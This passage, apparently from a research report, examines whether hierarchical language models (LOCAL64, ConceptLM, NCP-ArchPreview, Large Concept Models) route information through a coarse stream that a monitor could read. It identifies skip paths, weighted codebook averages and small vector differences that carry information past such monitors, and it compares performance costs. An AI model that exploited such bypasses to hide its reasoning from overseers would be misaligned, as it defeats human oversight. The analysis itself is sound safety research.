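Ho and colleagues also compared the vectors with the model's vocabulary. Each vector enters the second Transformer as two inputs. The nearest matches to one input often reflected the last token of the block just read, while those to the other were usually unintuitive or an end-of-text marker. They conclude that the vectors summarize the earlier context instead of outlining the next block. A strict chokepoint can therefore be hard to read, at least with this simple method.

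### LOCAL64 and its 64-byte window

LOCAL64 meets every condition except the one on the decoder. Its encoder passes each of the four bytes in a patch through a small feedforward network and averages the results, so each patch vector depends only on its own four bytes. The decoder has no skip path from the encoder, but its 64-byte windows cross patch boundaries, and it can reach 127 bytes, or roughly 20 English words. It could therefore respond to a codeword in the previous sentence without the global model.

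*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* compares LOCAL64 with a token model that has the same 26-layer main network and a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Both have about 350 million parameters and trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The researchers gave both models the same preceding text when scoring them.

| | LOCAL64 | Token model |
|---|---|---|
| Text, bits per byte | 0.991 | 0.945 |
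| Code, bits per byte | 0.656 | 0.600 |
| Mathematics, bits per byte | 1.102 | 1.039 |
| Recall of facts | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| Character tasks after fine-tuning | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The token model predicts better than LOCAL64 in all three domains. LOCAL64 is clearly better only on tasks such as counting or reversing letters, and only after fine-tuning. The overall gap shrank from 0.113 to 0.048 bits per byte between the first 2 billion bytes of training and the end, so longer training might have narrowed it further.

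The comparison does not show how much closing a bypass hurts performance, because LOCAL64 has a bypass and still does worse. The two models also differ in how they segment text and in the starting values of their embeddings, and each was trained only once. Retraining LOCAL64 with a decoder that restarts at each patch would measure the effect of closing the bypass. This would take little compute, since the original training run took about 57 hours. There is some reason to expect a small effect, because MegaByte did no worse on text without its cross-patch attention.

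### Restricting the skip paths

A developer could keep skip paths but restrict what they carry. Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026), in *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, do this in a model for radio signals. Its decoder is a U-Net that uses the vector at the bottleneck to filter each skip path. The filter is meant to remove noise and interfering signals, not to support monitoring. Whatever passes the filter still bypasses the bottleneck, so a monitor at the bottleneck could miss it.

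A stricter two-level H-Net would keep the skip path between patch vectors and remove the one between bytes. The decoder would receive the raw bytes of the current patch instead, and its running state would have to reset at every boundary. A monitor could then cover the remaining skip path by reading the outer patch vectors. No published test of such a model seems to exist, so its cost is unknown.

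### Discrete codes in the coarse stream

Another way to restrict the coarse stream is to replace its continuous vectors with entries from a fixed list, which resemble tokens. Two related designs appear to do this.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConceptLM, which averages the vectors of four tokens into a "concept" and trains a small module to predict the next concept. To make the concepts discrete, it cuts each concept vector into segments and learns a codebook (a short list of typical values) for each. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger, 8.9-billion-parameter version based on Olmo 3 7B.

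With S codebooks of N entries each, one choice from every codebook gives

S × log₂ N bits.

| | ConceptLM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | NCP-ArchPreview |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | 32 | 32 |
| Entries in each | 64 | 128 |
| Bits per concept, with one choice per codebook | 192 | 224 |
| Bits needed to list any four tokens | about 68 | about 66 |

A 224-bit concept code could identify all four tokens with about 158 bits left over, but its capacity is still far less than the 65,536 nominal bits of a continuous vector of the same width. A monitor could log every code exactly, using 28 bytes per concept.

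Both models, however, pass on a weighted average of all the entries in each codebook instead of selecting one. If a codebook contained only the values 0 and 1, selecting one would carry one bit, but an average could be any value between them, such as 0.37 or 0.371. In NCP-ArchPreview, each segment has 128 weights that add to one, so 127 of them can vary freely. Across 32 segments this gives 4,064 free numbers, almost as many as the 4,096 in an unrestricted vector. The averages must stay between the codebook entries, but the 224-bit limit does not apply to them. Both teams used averages because training cannot adjust a network through the selection of a single entry.

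Token-level states also reach the decoder. Both models add the predicted concept ĉ to the encoder's state at each token position:

decoder input = hₜ + ĉ.

NCP-ArchPreview also connects its encoder layers to its decoder layers. The decoder can attend to all earlier tokens, so it can use distant text without information from the concepts. The 32 token-level layers do about 94% of the computation, and the eight concept layers do the rest. The coarse stream in these models supplements an ordinary language model.

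The coarse stream does influence the output of NCP-ArchPreview. Training only the codebooks and the layers that predict the weights, with the rest of the model frozen, raised its average score on code from 30.0 to 32.7. A probe on the concepts might therefore detect something useful, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

According to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the concept module takes its own earlier predictions as input during generation. This adds to the concern because a result from the module's last layer could return to its first layer without passing through a sampled token, much as in Coconut.

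A developer could turn such a model into a strict design by making one choice per codebook and giving the decoder only the resulting code and the tokens of the current group. Neither team tested this. The codes would have no human meaning at first, so someone would have to work out what each one stood for.

### Vectors that decode to sentences

Large Concept Models, which Barrault and colleagues introduced in 2024, come closest to having a readable coarse stream. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* explains that these models treat each sentence as one unit and predict a vector for the next sentence. This vector belongs to an existing space of sentence representations, and a fixed decoder turns it into text. A monitor could use the same decoder to read what the model is about to write.

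A fixed decoder has an advantage over one trained with the model, because further training of the global model cannot change which sentence a given vector decodes to. But the sentence may omit some of the information in the vector, since the decoder maps continuous vectors to discrete text and many slightly different vectors produce the same sentence. For example, v and v + δ might both decode to "The meeting is on Monday." If the global model receives the exact vector as input at the next step, it can respond to δ, but a monitor that reads only the sentence cannot detect δ. The decoded sentence also doesn't include the reason for the statement it makes.

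One remedy would be to decode every vector into text and encode that text again before the next step:

v′ = Encode(Decode(v)).

Both v and v + δ would then return as the same vector, so δ would be lost. This would restore something like the sampled-token bottleneck, once per sentence. The global model could still attend to states it had stored while processing earlier sentences, so the remedy would limit long chains of hidden reasoning more than it would limit information.

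*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) applies a similar separation to reasoning. A planner produces groups of vectors, and a separate decoder turns each group into a piece of text. The decoder receives only the current group and the words it has already written in that piece, so the question and the earlier text can influence it only through the planner's vectors. But the planner continues from its own vectors, not from the decoded words, so the text describes the reasoning without affecting it.

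Predicting vectors directly can also reduce performance, as Ho and colleagues found when they trained their global model to predict the vector of the next block. They warn that errors would accumulate from block to block because a vector, unlike a token, cannot be rounded to the nearest valid symbol.

### Would a developer choose such a design?

Many published improvements to hierarchical models have come from widening the connections between levels. Adding cross-attention to more decoder layers improved BLT. In a smaller version of NCP-ArchPreview, the connections between modules lowered the loss from 2.2315 to 2.2265. Ho and colleagues got better predictions by giving the decoder more inputs derived from each vector, and suggest that access to several recent block vectors could help substantially.

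Only some of these changes harm monitoring. Extra inputs derived from the same vector, like BLT's cross-attention, create no bypass. Access to several block vectors would only require the monitor to read all of those vectors. The connection from encoder to decoder in NCP-ArchPreview widens a bypass, but all the connections between modules together reduced the loss by only about 0.2%.

Isolating patches from each other also has commercial benefits unrelated to safety. In the word-based model, a word always produces the same encoder output, so an operator can store the vectors of common words and skip the encoder for them. Neitemeier and colleagues note that this does not work for SpaceByte, because its byte-level layers read across words. The word-based model also handled misspelled prompts better than the token model, and it trained almost twice as fast on German. Block Transformer is fast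 largely because its decoder never has to process earlier blocks.

A developer might still prefer a model with no coarse stream. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* uses a coarser level only during training and removes it before the model generates text. A billion-parameter model trained this way solved 11.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 8.8% after ordinary training. The model runs as an ordinary Transformer, so a developer can get some of the benefits of hierarchy without a coarse stream that could be monitored.

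A strict design looks practical for a system that needs close monitoring. The word-based model scored an average of 0.4 percentage points lower on benchmarks other than LAMBADA, and it needed a third more memory for its parameters. But the extra memory would be justified only if a probe on the word vectors detected misbehaviour that a probe on an ordinary model missed, and nobody seems to have compared the two.
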